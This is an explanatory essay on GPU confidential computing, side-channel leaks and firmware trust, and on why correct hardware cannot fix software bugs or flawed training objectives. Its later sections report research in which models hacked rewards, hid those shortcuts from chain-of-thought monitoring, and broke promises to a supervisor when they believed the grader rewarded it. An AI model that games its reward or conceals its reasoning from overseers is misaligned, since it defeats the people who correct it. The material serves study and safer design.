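| Driver commands to the GPU System Processor | It can follow the queue's activity, and might make commands repeat, disappear or run out of order |
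| Memory transfers through the same processor | Larger transfers take longer, so timing hints at their size |
| Reports of memory faults | A visible pointer moves whenever a fault occurs |
| Commands for memory shared by the CPU and GPU | It might redirect the GPU to other commands, though signature checks may stop them from running |
| Commands to wipe freed memory | It can read the commands and alter the signal that the wipe has finished |
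| CUDA programs and their data | Unknown, because the software is closed-source |

The driver's command queue had the clearest leak. The command headers were unencrypted, as was a table giving the location of every item in the queue, which the host could use to find the active command. To measure the timing leak, the researchers logged all 4,394 memory transfers through the GPU System Processor during one virtual machine's lifetime. Transfers of up to 256 bytes took about the same time whatever their size, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer.

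The team did not report recovering a customer's data or model through any of these weaknesses. They told NVIDIA about all their findings and recommended encrypting the headers too. The uncertainty about CUDA matters because customers' models and data travel through it.

Customers who use several Blackwell GPUs also depend on software they can't verify. Fabric Manager, a program on the host, sets up the NVLink switches and so determines where traffic between GPUs can go. Yin and Wang of Phala found that a customer on a B300 server could verify the virtual machine and each GPU, and could see whether the links were working. But the customer had no signed evidence of which version of Fabric Manager was running, how the operator had configured it, or what routes it had programmed into the switches.

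Blackwell encrypts this traffic, so a wrong route alone shouldn't reveal the data. It could still cut GPUs off from each other or show the operator how much they communicate. A customer with a single GPU doesn't have this problem. Yin and Wang suggest running Fabric Manager in its own attested virtual machine and having the system sign the routes.

### Learning from a neighbour's timing

Encryption doesn't close side channels such as the time a computation takes, and the leak can reach another customer as well as the operator.

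*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a customer on one GPU can learn about a language model on another GPU in the same server. The attacker's program repeatedly times reads of its own data in the host's memory. When the other GPU writes to many different pages, the IOMMU has to look up many addresses in tables in the same memory. These lookups compete with the attacker's reads and slow them. In one test the difference was about 80 nanoseconds.

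The slowdown lasts while the model generates an answer, so its duration indicates the answer's length. The attacker's estimates ranked answers by length almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. Some models give much shorter replies when they refuse a request. For these models, the attacker could tell refusals from ordinary answers with up to 95.5% accuracy, averaged over the two kinds. The attacker can therefore infer that the model refused another customer's request without reading the conversation.

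The attack worked on about two-thirds of newly started models, and only on those that constantly moved data to the host's memory. A more realistic serving system, which moved data in bursts, leaked too little to be useful to an attacker. Turning off the IOMMU removed the signal, but this is a poor defense because the IOMMU also restricts which parts of the host's memory each GPU can reach. Putting customers on separate memory controllers nearly eliminated the leak without removing that restriction.

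Dividing one GPU between customers creates other leaks. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature gives each customer a separate partition of the hardware. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found in *PAGE404* that partitions on the GH200, which combines a CPU and a Hopper GPU, still share counters that track which pages of host memory the GPU uses often. The driver uses these counters to decide which pages to move closer to the GPU. A program in one partition could watch for delays in these moves and identify the language model in another about 90% of the time. It could also estimate the length of the text being processed to within about five tokens on average.

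NVIDIA told the researchers that it doesn't consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted customers don't share NVLink. The researchers replied that the attack doesn't require customers to share it. NVIDIA is right that the leak is coarse, since neither this attack nor the one by Song and colleagues recovers text or weights. For some customers, though, even a refusal or the name of a secret model may be sensitive.

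Both experiments tested the ordinary separation between customers, not confidential mode. Confidential mode turns off the GPU's performance counters, but these attacks didn't use them. The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) calls side channels specific to language models in protected environments an open problem.

The operator can measure timing more precisely than a neighbouring tenant can. In October 2025, Flashbots' *T-time attack analysis* assessed an attack that may let a malicious host recover data from an Intel confidential virtual machine if the running time of a program inside depends on that data. Flashbots, which builds software for Ethereum, concluded that its own products were safe because it trusts its cloud providers not to tamper with the host. That trust may be sensible, but confidential computing was meant to make it unnecessary.

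### Data left in memory

A GPU can also leak data after a job has finished. In 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf described LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. These GPUs didn't clear a small, fast memory inside the chip between programs, so the next program could read what the previous one had left. The researchers used the flaw to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user. They did not find it in the NVIDIA GPUs they tested.

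In confidential mode, the H100 wipes leftover data from its main memory. The driver sends signed commands to wipe memory when a program frees it, and the GPU wipes the memory and deletes the session keys before a reset exposes the memory to the host. However, Gu and colleagues found that the signal confirming a wipe has finished is unprotected. A malicious host that faked this signal might get the driver to reuse memory too early, although nobody has shown that this would expose anything.

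### Trusting the manufacturer

Every check so far relies on hardware and software from the manufacturer. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained why this is hard to avoid in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He altered a compiler so that it added a secret password to the login program whenever it compiled that program. He also made it add both alterations to any new copy of the compiler. He could then remove them from the source code, so that anyone who read it would find nothing wrong, and every new compiler would still produce login programs with the secret password.

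Thompson's attack would also get past attestation if someone corrupted the tools that NVIDIA uses to build GPU firmware. A verifier compares the firmware's hash with a value from NVIDIA, and the corrupted version would have a valid signature and the expected hash. Independent experts could look for this by compiling the source with a different, trusted set of tools and comparing the results, but NVIDIA keeps most of the source secret. The use of this attack against GPU firmware is conjecture, although Thompson's original attack was real.

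Thieves have stolen signing keys. In 2022, hackers broke into NVIDIA and leaked two of its certificates for signing Windows software, and criminals used them to disguise malware as NVIDIA's. Both certificates had expired, but Windows could still accept drivers signed with them. A year later, a break-in at the computer maker MSI exposed private keys that some of its machines relied on to check their start-up firmware. Neither case is known to have involved the keys for GPU firmware or attestation. Stealing those would be far more serious, because a thief might be able to certify a fake GPU as genuine.

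Researchers have also hidden malicious circuits in processors. In 2008, a University of Illinois team added about 1,300 logic gates to a processor design, which gave an attacker who knew the secret full access to the machine. In 2016, a University of Michigan team made a working chip with a much smaller trigger, which slowly stored charge until it switched on. They argued that someone at the factory could add it without the designers' knowledge. These experiments show such sabotage is possible, but there is no public evidence of it in a commercial AI accelerator.

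NVIDIA states in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Customers can't use attestation to check this, because it measures firmware and settings rather than circuits, and the circuits themselves produce the report. If NVIDIA supplied the design, a laboratory could take a chip apart layer by layer and compare the two. But this destroys the chip, so customers would still have to assume that their other chips were the same.

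## Why correct hardware cannot repair flawed software

Even if every circuit in an accelerator matched its maker's design, the chip would still run whatever program its owner loaded, including any mistakes in it. *Faithful execution* means that the machine carries out a program's instructions exactly, while *program correctness* means that those instructions, when carried out exactly, do what the program's designers intended.

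Let $P(x)$ be the result that program $P$ gives for input $x$ on a machine that runs without errors, and let $g(x)$ be the result the designers wanted. The program is correct if $P(x)=g(x)$ for every input it will receive. The safeguards described so far all help the machine return $P(x)$, but none of them uses $g$.

The same program can be right for one user and wrong for another. The squared distances of the numbers 2, 4 and 6 from their mean add up to 8. A program that calculates variance by dividing this total by 3 gives 2.67, which is right for someone who wants the variance of just these three numbers. Someone who wants to estimate the variance of a larger population from this sample should normally divide by 2 and get 4. Both users run the same instructions on the same bits, so nothing in the machine's state could show which of them has a bug.

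### The premises of the argument

The argument that hardware checks can't find such mistakes has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A hardware check compares the machine's state with a rule fixed in advance, without reference to what the program is for.
2. A logic error, which is a mistake in the program's own instructions, produces states that obey every such rule.
3. The check therefore has nothing to detect.

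The first premise holds for most of the safeguards. An error-correcting code accepts any data whose check bits match, and secure boot accepts any firmware with a valid signature. Checksums on a matrix product test only the multiplication, so they pass even when the program loads the wrong matrix. Attestation lets customers choose which hashes to accept for their own software, but a matching hash shows only that the software is the version somebody approved.

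The second premise is too strong. Some logic errors, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array, do break general rules, and hardware can detect some of them.

Detecting a software error doesn't repair it. A memory controller can repair a flipped bit because the check bits hold enough information to work out the original word. If the program was wrong from the start, the machine never held a correct version to restore. Hardware can stop the program, but somebody has to decide what it should have done.

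### Checking a file transfer at its ends

Network engineers have a related argument about where to put checks. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, considered how to copy a file from computer A to computer B without damage. They listed five threats:

- the disk may return wrong data;
- the software may make a mistake while copying the data;
- the processor or its memory may have a passing error;
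- the network may lose, change or duplicate part of the file;
- either computer may crash partway through.

A perfectly reliable network would remove only the threat of data being lost or changed in transit. Engineers could also protect every other step, but for the software this "requires writing correct programs, which task is quite difficult".

The alternative is to check the finished copy. Computer B reads the file back from its own disk, calculates a checksum and sends it to A, which compares it with the checksum of the original. If the two checksums differ, the program starts again. This one test can catch damage from any of the threats, including the software mistakes, because it doesn't depend on how the damage happened.

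An incident at MIT shows what can happen without such a test. Gateway computers connected several local networks there, and a checksum protected each packet on every hop from one gateway to the next. Application programmers assumed that this made the whole journey reliable, but nothing protected the data inside a gateway. One gateway began to swap a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied between buffers. The next hop's checksum covered the already swapped data, so it did not detect the error. Over time this corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old printed listings.

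Low-level checks are still worth having because they save time. Suppose a network loses one packet in 100 and the program can only resend the whole file. A file of 100 packets arrives complete 37% of the time, so it takes about three attempts on average. A file of 1,000 packets would take about 23,000 attempts. Error correction in an accelerator's memory saves time in a similar way, since a long training run could make little progress if every flipped bit forced a restart.

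Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline, "not an absolute rule", because the right checks depend on the application. In a live phone call, resending damaged packets would cause disruptive delays, and the listener can ask the speaker to repeat something. Resending suits a recorded message better, because delay does less harm and the listener can't ask for a repeat.

The file transfer is also an unusually easy case because the copy should equal the original, and the original is available for comparison. A language model's answer usually has no such original. Even in a file transfer, the checksum can't show that the user chose the right file.

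### Two healthy computers on Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket exploded in June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. It carried two inertial reference systems, which measure the rocket's orientation and movement, so that one could take over if the other broke. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains that this didn't help because both units had the same hardware and software.

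The software came largely from Ariane 4. One part, which aligned the unit before launch, kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, although it no longer served a purpose on Ariane 5. It converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large to fit.

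The backup unit shut down first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had never occurred, and the rocket broke up.

The accident supports only part of the argument about hardware checks, because the unit did detect a problem. The number didn't fit, so the processor raised an exception, a signal that it can't complete an instruction. The specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any exception. That makes sense if one unit has broken and the other still works, but here it led to the loss of "two still healthy critical units of equipment". The board thought the units could instead have continued to supply their best estimates.

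The engineers had found seven variables whose conversion might fail and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the processor's workload below 80% and partly because they believed those values would stay within safe limits. They did not check this belief against data on the rocket's planned path.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Separately written programs might not fail together as identical ones do. In *N-version programming*, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system accepts the answer that most versions give. The expected benefit depends on the versions failing independently.

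In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested that assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested "gold" program.

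Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right results on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 such tests would have been expected if their failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

Voting would still have helped a lot. The published counts are enough to calculate how often at least two versions in an average group of three would fail together.

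| Arrangement | Failures per million tests |
|---|---|
| One version, on average | 702 |
| At least two of three, as observed | 37 |
| At least two of three, if failures were independent | About 1 |

A group of three would therefore have failed about 19 times less often than a single version, a far smaller gain than if the versions failed independently. The true rate of wrong majorities may be somewhat lower, because two versions can fail in different ways and so disagree.

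About half of the faults affected more than one version. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but small angles have almost identical cosines, so rounding can hide a difference between them. When testing whether three points lie on a straight line, others forgot that the angle at the middle point is then 180 degrees rather than zero. The researchers blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, since the specification was clear on these points.

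The experiment covered one problem, and the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs, and they didn't conclude that the method never works. Some of the method's supporters attacked the study anyway. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says that critics made inaccurate statements about the researchers' work.

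Interest in the method has revived because language models have made extra versions cheap to write, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). But those versions may not fail independently. If one model writes all of them, they may well share more mistakes than programs written by students at two universities.

### Three bugs in Claude

Even correct source code can produce a wrong result, because other software translates it and decides where it runs. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributed worse answers from its Claude models over the previous weeks entirely to three bugs in the company's infrastructure.

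The first bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer prompts. It affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 until a routine load-balancing change raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. The second bug, a wrong setting on TPU servers, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Some users who asked a question in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.

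The third bug involved the TPU compiler. To choose each token, the software finds the most probable candidates and picks one at random. Claude calculated the probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler converted some operations to the 32-bit format used by part of the TPU. As a result, the token ranked most probable could differ between steps.

As a simplified example, suppose one step finds that the highest probability is 0.501, and the next keeps only tokens with at least that probability. If the second step stores the same probability in bfloat16, the value rounds to 0.5, and the software drops the token it should have ranked first. The hardware has followed its instructions correctly, so a second TPU would drop the same token.

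Anthropic had noticed missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another compiler bug. This bug caused a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens to sometimes return completely wrong results, but only with certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests.

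The symptoms could easily have suggested a defective chip, because they changed depending on which operations ran before and after, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors, which was a useful clue. Anthropic's routine evaluations had missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

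### Hardware that limits the harm from software flaws

Processor designers have built several features to contain software flaws, and these features are the best objection to the claim that hardware checks can't detect such flaws. Microsoft reported in 2019 that about 70% of the security flaws it fixed each year involved unsafe use of memory, so a feature that blocks these errors can prevent a lot of harm.

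*No-execute memory* uses a bit in the page table to mark a page as data. If an attacker exploits a flaw to write instructions into that page, the processor will not run them. Attackers responded by stringing together fragments of the program's own code, which the processor still runs.

*Memory tagging* catches many accesses to the wrong piece of memory. In Arm's version, each 16-byte block has a four-bit tag, and so does each pointer, the value a program uses to locate data. The processor can report an error if the two tags differ. With only 16 possible tags, a pointer to the wrong block has about a one-in-16 chance of matching. *Implicit Memory Tagging*, by Sullivan and colleagues, proposes a version for GPUs that includes the tag when calculating the error-correcting check bits. The error-correcting circuit then detects a wrong tag as a memory error, which lets it catch some software bugs.

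CHERI, developed by the University of Cambridge and SRI International, replaces ordinary pointers with *capabilities*. A capability contains an address, the limits of the memory it gives access to, and permissions such as reading or writing. A program can narrow these limits but can't widen them, and the hardware marks a capability as invalid if the program tampers with it. If a program tries to read the ninth element of an eight-element array, the hardware therefore raises an exception instead of returning data from outside the array.

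The IOMMU similarly limits a GPU's access to the host's memory, but it can't check the data that the GPU writes to permitted locations, which is how *GPUBreach* bypassed it.

These features show that the second premise is false for errors that break an access rule. CHERI also slightly qualifies the first premise, because the software gives the hardware the location where each array ends. This location captures a small part of what the programmer meant, in a form that a circuit can enforce.

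But a permitted memory access can still be the wrong one. In one of Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, a line of code that needed the coordinates of three points used the first point's vertical coordinate for the second point as well. This error made the program fail 1,297 times in a million tests. Both values were in the same array and the program was allowed to read both, so none of these features would have detected the error. They would probably also have missed the cosine mistake and Anthropic's routing bug.

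### The break-in at NHN Cloud

These features also depend on the operating system and drivers, the privileged software that sets them up. On 6 December 2026, the South Korean provider NHN Cloud disclosed that attackers had exploited flaws in NVIDIA GPU drivers to get into its data centre in Gwangju. About 200 institutions and commercial clients use the site for AI work, according to *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026).

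The attackers first got into a container, which isolates an application but shares the core of the host's operating system. The company later found malware on some hypervisors, the software that keeps customers' virtual machines apart. Some virtual machines on those hypervisors had communicated with outside computers.

Much is still unknown:

- *The flaws.* NHN Cloud hasn't named them or the driver versions. NVIDIA had published five serious driver flaws on 30 September, but ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether the attackers used any of those.
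- *The route.* The company hasn't explained how the attackers got from the container to the hypervisors. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* considers a flaw in the privileged driver a plausible route, but an unconfirmed one.
- *The timing.* The company logged the first attempt on 29 November and is still working out when the attackers succeeded.
- *The damage.* It hasn't given the number of affected customers. It has confirmed no leak of personal data, which is weaker than the "no data stolen" in one TechRadar headline. Faisal reports that the company also said the content of services on the affected servers had been exposed.

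None of these reports mentions a hardware fault. If they are right about the driver, better error correction would not have helped, nor would checking the driver's signature, since a genuine NVIDIA driver can contain flaws. An IOMMU or memory tagging might have limited the damage, depending on the kind of flaw and how NHN Cloud had set up its machines.

### How engineers find logic errors

Engineers usually check a program by testing it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the ones they wanted, so somebody has to supply some values of $g(x)$. Tests can easily miss rare errors. The worst program in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on about 1% of inputs, yet it had about a one-in-seven chance of passing all 200 tests that each version faced.

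Even if a program passes all $n$ random tests, the tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. The six programs that passed all million tests might still fail up to about three times in a million. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that statistical testing can't establish the reliability needed where lives depend on the software. Random tests are also weak evidence of security, because an attacker will look for the rare input that makes a program fail.

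Engineers can run far more tests if they compare a program's output with that of a reference implementation, a second program they trust, because nobody has to work out each answer by hand. The gold program provided the reference answers for the interceptor software, and ordinary processors provided them for Anthropic. But if both programs contain the same mistake, they will produce the same wrong answer. In two earlier experiments on N-version programming, the researchers assumed that matching outputs were correct, so they could have missed any errors the versions shared.

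*Formal verification* can cover every input. Engineers write a precise specification and prove mathematically that the program satisfies it. CompCert, a compiler for the C language, has a computer-checked proof that its translation preserves the source program's behaviour. A similar proof for a TPU compiler could rule out bugs like the one that affected Claude. It wouldn't rule out mistakes in the source program, because the compiler would preserve those too.

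A proof is also only as good as its specification. The Ariane 5 project partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the requirements for the inertial reference systems. A proof that used Ariane 4's range of velocities could have correctly shown that the number always fitted into 16 bits. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) therefore treats the accident as a system engineering problem. Engineers could have stated the missing requirement as a range of velocities. Specifying a good answer from a language model is much harder, so developers train the model toward a goal they can measure, which may be the wrong one.

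## Why correct hardware cannot repair a training objective

An objective can go wrong at several points between what people want and the number a chip calculates. Suppose a company wants a model that writes good summaries. Its researchers can't measure "good" directly, so they design a substitute, such as the score human raters would give. Engineers write code to calculate that score, and an accelerator runs the code on each summary the model produces. Training then adjusts the model's weights to maximize the resulting number, called the reward.

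### Three gaps between the goal and the reward

Any one summary has four values:

- $G$ is how good the summary really is for the people who wanted the model;
- $D$ is its score under the objective the researchers designed;
- $C$ is the reward the code gives on a machine without errors;
- $V$ is the reward the accelerator actually calculates.

The difference between the calculated reward and the intended goal is the sum of three parts:

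$$V-G=\underbrace{(V-C)}_{\text{hardware error}}+\underbrace{(C-D)}_{\text{coding error}}+\underbrace{(D-G)}_{\text{design error}}$$

Suppose a summary copied word for word from an article deserves a reward of 2, but raters like copying and would give it a 5. A bug in the code reverses the sign, so the code computes −5. A particle strike then flips the sign bit of the stored reward, changing it back to 5. The hardware error is 10, the coding error is −10 and the design error is 3, so the reward is 3 too high. If an error-correcting code repairs the flipped bit, the reward returns to −5, which is 7 too low. Accidental flips will rarely help like this, but the repair always restores the value the code computed, whether or not that value is right.

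Attestation deals with a different part of the first gap. Someone may have replaced the company's training code with a version that gives $C'$, so that

$$V-C=(V-C')+(C'-C).$$

Error-correcting codes, checksums and replay can reduce $V-C'$. Attestation can expose a swap, which causes $C'-C$, if the company has recorded the hash of the code it approved. Neither difference contains $D$ or $G$, so both can be zero while the model trains toward the wrong thing.

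### A reward with the wrong sign

An OpenAI team once made a coding error that turned its objective upside down. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wanted GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. Their method had three stages:

1. Hired labellers read a passage with four possible continuations and chose the most positive one.
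2. The researchers trained a second network, called a *reward model*, to predict these choices by giving each continuation a score $r$.
3. GPT-2 wrote about two million continuations, and training adjusted its weights to raise their scores.

Raising the score alone would have made the text incoherent, so the reward also included a penalty for moving too far from the original model:

$$R=r-\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\rho}.$$

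Here $\pi$ is the probability the model in training gives to a continuation, $\rho$ is the probability the original model gives to it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. When the code was correct, labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's for 88% of the passages.

While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the combined effect was to keep the text fluent. Training in effect maximised

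$$-r-\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\rho},$$

which favours the lowest-scoring text that still reads like natural language. The labellers' instructions were to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The model therefore soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the passage it started from. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed only after it had finished.

The paper's formula for the ideal model shows how strong this effect can be. The model writes each continuation with a probability proportional to $\rho\,e^{r/\beta}$ if the sign is right and $\rho\,e^{-r/\beta}$ if it is reversed. Suppose the original model writes something offensive once in a thousand attempts, offensive text scores −4, everything else scores 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Since $e^{8}$ is about 3,000, correct training would make offensive text about 3,000 times rarer, or one continuation in three million. Reversing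 the sign would make about 75% of all continuations offensive.

### One flipped bit and one wrong minus sign

A particle strike can also reverse the sign of a reward, because a single bit holds the sign of a number. The team trained on batches of 1,024 continuations, so two million continuations made about 1,950 batches. In simplified form, each batch changes the weights by

$$u=\frac{1}{1024}\sum_{i=1}^{1024} r_i\,g_i,$$

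where $g_i$ is the change that would make continuation $i$ more likely. (The team's actual method, proximal policy optimisation, is more complicated.) If the sign bit of $r_1$ flips, the update changes by $2r_1g_1/1024$. The other 1,023 rewards still count in the right direction, and the next batch starts with correct ones. If the code reverses the sign, every $u$ becomes $-u$.

| | Flipped sign bit in memory | Reversed sign in the code |
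|---|---|---|
| Rewards affected | One in about two million | All of them |
| Effect on training | One reward counts the wrong way in one batch | Every batch pushes the model the wrong way |
| Error-correcting code | Restores the right reward | Preserves the wrong reward |
| Repeating the work on another chip | Gives a different result | Gives the same result |
| Attestation | Passes | Passes, if the company approved the code |

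The error-correcting code treats the two cases differently because it compares the stored reward only with the check bits calculated from it. When the program calculates $-r$, the memory controller calculates check bits for $-r$, and every later read confirms that the number hasn't changed. If a particle strike corrected the sign of one of these rewards, the controller would restore the wrong sign.

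The engineers could probably have caught the bug with a simple software test that trained the model briefly on one pleasant and one offensive continuation and checked which became more likely. Someone would still have had to decide which result was correct.

### When the code is right and the objective is wrong

The same project also had a design error. The team trained GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 comparisons by labellers. The model learned to copy whole sentences, which it did 71% of the time for the Reddit posts and 98% for the news articles.

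Labellers preferred the results to summaries written by people for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were using copying as a quick sign of accuracy, so the reward measured something other than the quality the researchers wanted. But copying also made the summaries more accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of news articles, 29 were accurate, compared with six from the original model. People could therefore reasonably disagree about how large the design error was.

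They could also disagree about $G$ itself, so treating it as one number is a simplification. When the researchers chose the best of four continuations or summaries, they agreed with each other only about 60% of the time. On positive continuations, they agreed with the hired labellers 38% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Some labels are simply the wrong way round. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, call flipped preferences "ubiquitous" in human feedback. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability $p$, and a recorded choice is reversed with probability $\varepsilon$. The data will then show a preference for A with probability

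$$p(1-\varepsilon)+(1-p)\varepsilon.$$

If $p$ is 0.9 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, this gives 0.74, so A looks less popular than it is. Xu and colleagues estimate the chance of a flip separately for each comparison and change the training loss to allow for it.

Bad labels can reverse a reward even when the code has no sign error. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports an experiment that trained a leading reward model on 1,000 pairs of answers in which the harmful answer was labeled as the better one. All the pairs came from one subject area, but the model's preferences also reversed in seven others.

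### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Current language models usually write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this *chain of thought* for signs of *reward hacking*, which means earning the reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task. A model might alter a test that its program fails instead of fixing the program. Most developers try not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, because the model may learn to hide its shortcuts. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalising "bad thoughts" had this effect and did not stop most of the misbehaviour.

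Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. It was a small run, and Google used it for no production model. The detailed results are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

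- signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%;
- words about hacking in its reasoning became 61% less frequent;
- the share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs of hacking are a fair measure of the number of hacks, silent hacks roughly quadrupled ($1.26\times36.4/11.2\approx4.1$). In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

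The coding error made the penalty cover text that the designers had meant to leave alone, and the hardware calculated that penalty correctly.

Anthropic has made similar mistakes in training models it released. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error affected fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes.

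Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, argues that somebody could have found the larger error by reading 100 random inputs to the reward function. If 8% of inputs contain the mistake, the chance that 100 of them include at least one is

$$1-0.92^{100}\approx 99.98\%.$$

At a rate of 0.01%, the chance is only about 1%. The reader must also know what to look for, and the sample must represent the whole run. Redwood also suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a recorded episode and checks whether the reward changes. If it does, the reward function has access to text it shouldn't have.

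The damage from these accidents isn't always large. OpenAI accidentally graded the reasoning of several of its models and concluded that the grading probably had little effect. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused the reviewer.

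### What a model learns from a correct reward

Even if all three gaps are zero for every training example, the model may not learn the intended goal. The reward applies to what the model does, and two models can do the same thing for different reasons. In two experiments, models did well in training but learned something other than what was intended. A game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right, and a network trained to recognise pneumonia in X-rays learned to recognise which hospital had taken them.

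A language model can also learn to pursue high scores from its *grader*, the automated process that evaluates its answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can distinguish this model from one that cares about the developers' wishes. Making the reward more accurate doesn't help, because both models would earn it.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish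 only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The researchers used documents because a model might disbelieve such claims in a prompt or recognise them as a test. They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a capabilities training run that included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise, with each figure based on about 300 attempts.

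| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference between the percentages matters more than either percentage alone. Both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often. The large difference in the late version suggests that its honesty depended mainly on what it expected the grader to reward.

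Fourteen coding tests gave a similar result. The documents described preferences about programming style, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. During training, o3 increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference instead of the users' or developers', though the strength of the trend varied between tests. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, o3's choices changed little.

Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. The grader's supposed preferences shifted the model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 points in a version that other researchers had trained to exploit its tests.

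These results show that training can make a model more sensitive to its grader while its score improves. Adding more varied examples may not solve the problem, because a model that predicts its grader correctly will do well on those too. The versions of o3 tested had no safety training, so the results don't show how the released model behaves.

### Chips that enforce limits

Some researchers and politicians want accelerators to enforce rules about their own use. A chip can already reject firmware without a valid signature, so it could perhaps also block its use in a forbidden training run. The main proposals cover where a chip is, who may use it and how much computation it may do.

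A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a random number, which the chip signs and returns. Signals can't travel faster than light, so if the round trip takes a time $t$, the chip is at most $ct/2$ from the server, where $c$ is the speed of light. For ten milliseconds this is about 1,500 kilometres. The owner of a smuggled chip can delay the answer, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner. The method fails if a thief extracts the chip's key and puts it in an ordinary computer near the server.

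A licensed chip works only while it has a signed licence, which expires after a set time or number of operations. A GPU that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second would use up a licence for $10^{21}$ operations in about 11.6 days. The owner then needs a new licence, and the issuer can refuse one for a chip that has gone missing.

Training a large model takes thousands of chips that exchange data quickly. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, proposed in 2024 letting each chip connect at full speed only to a fixed set of others. Customers could then use the chips for smaller jobs but couldn't combine them into a large training cluster.

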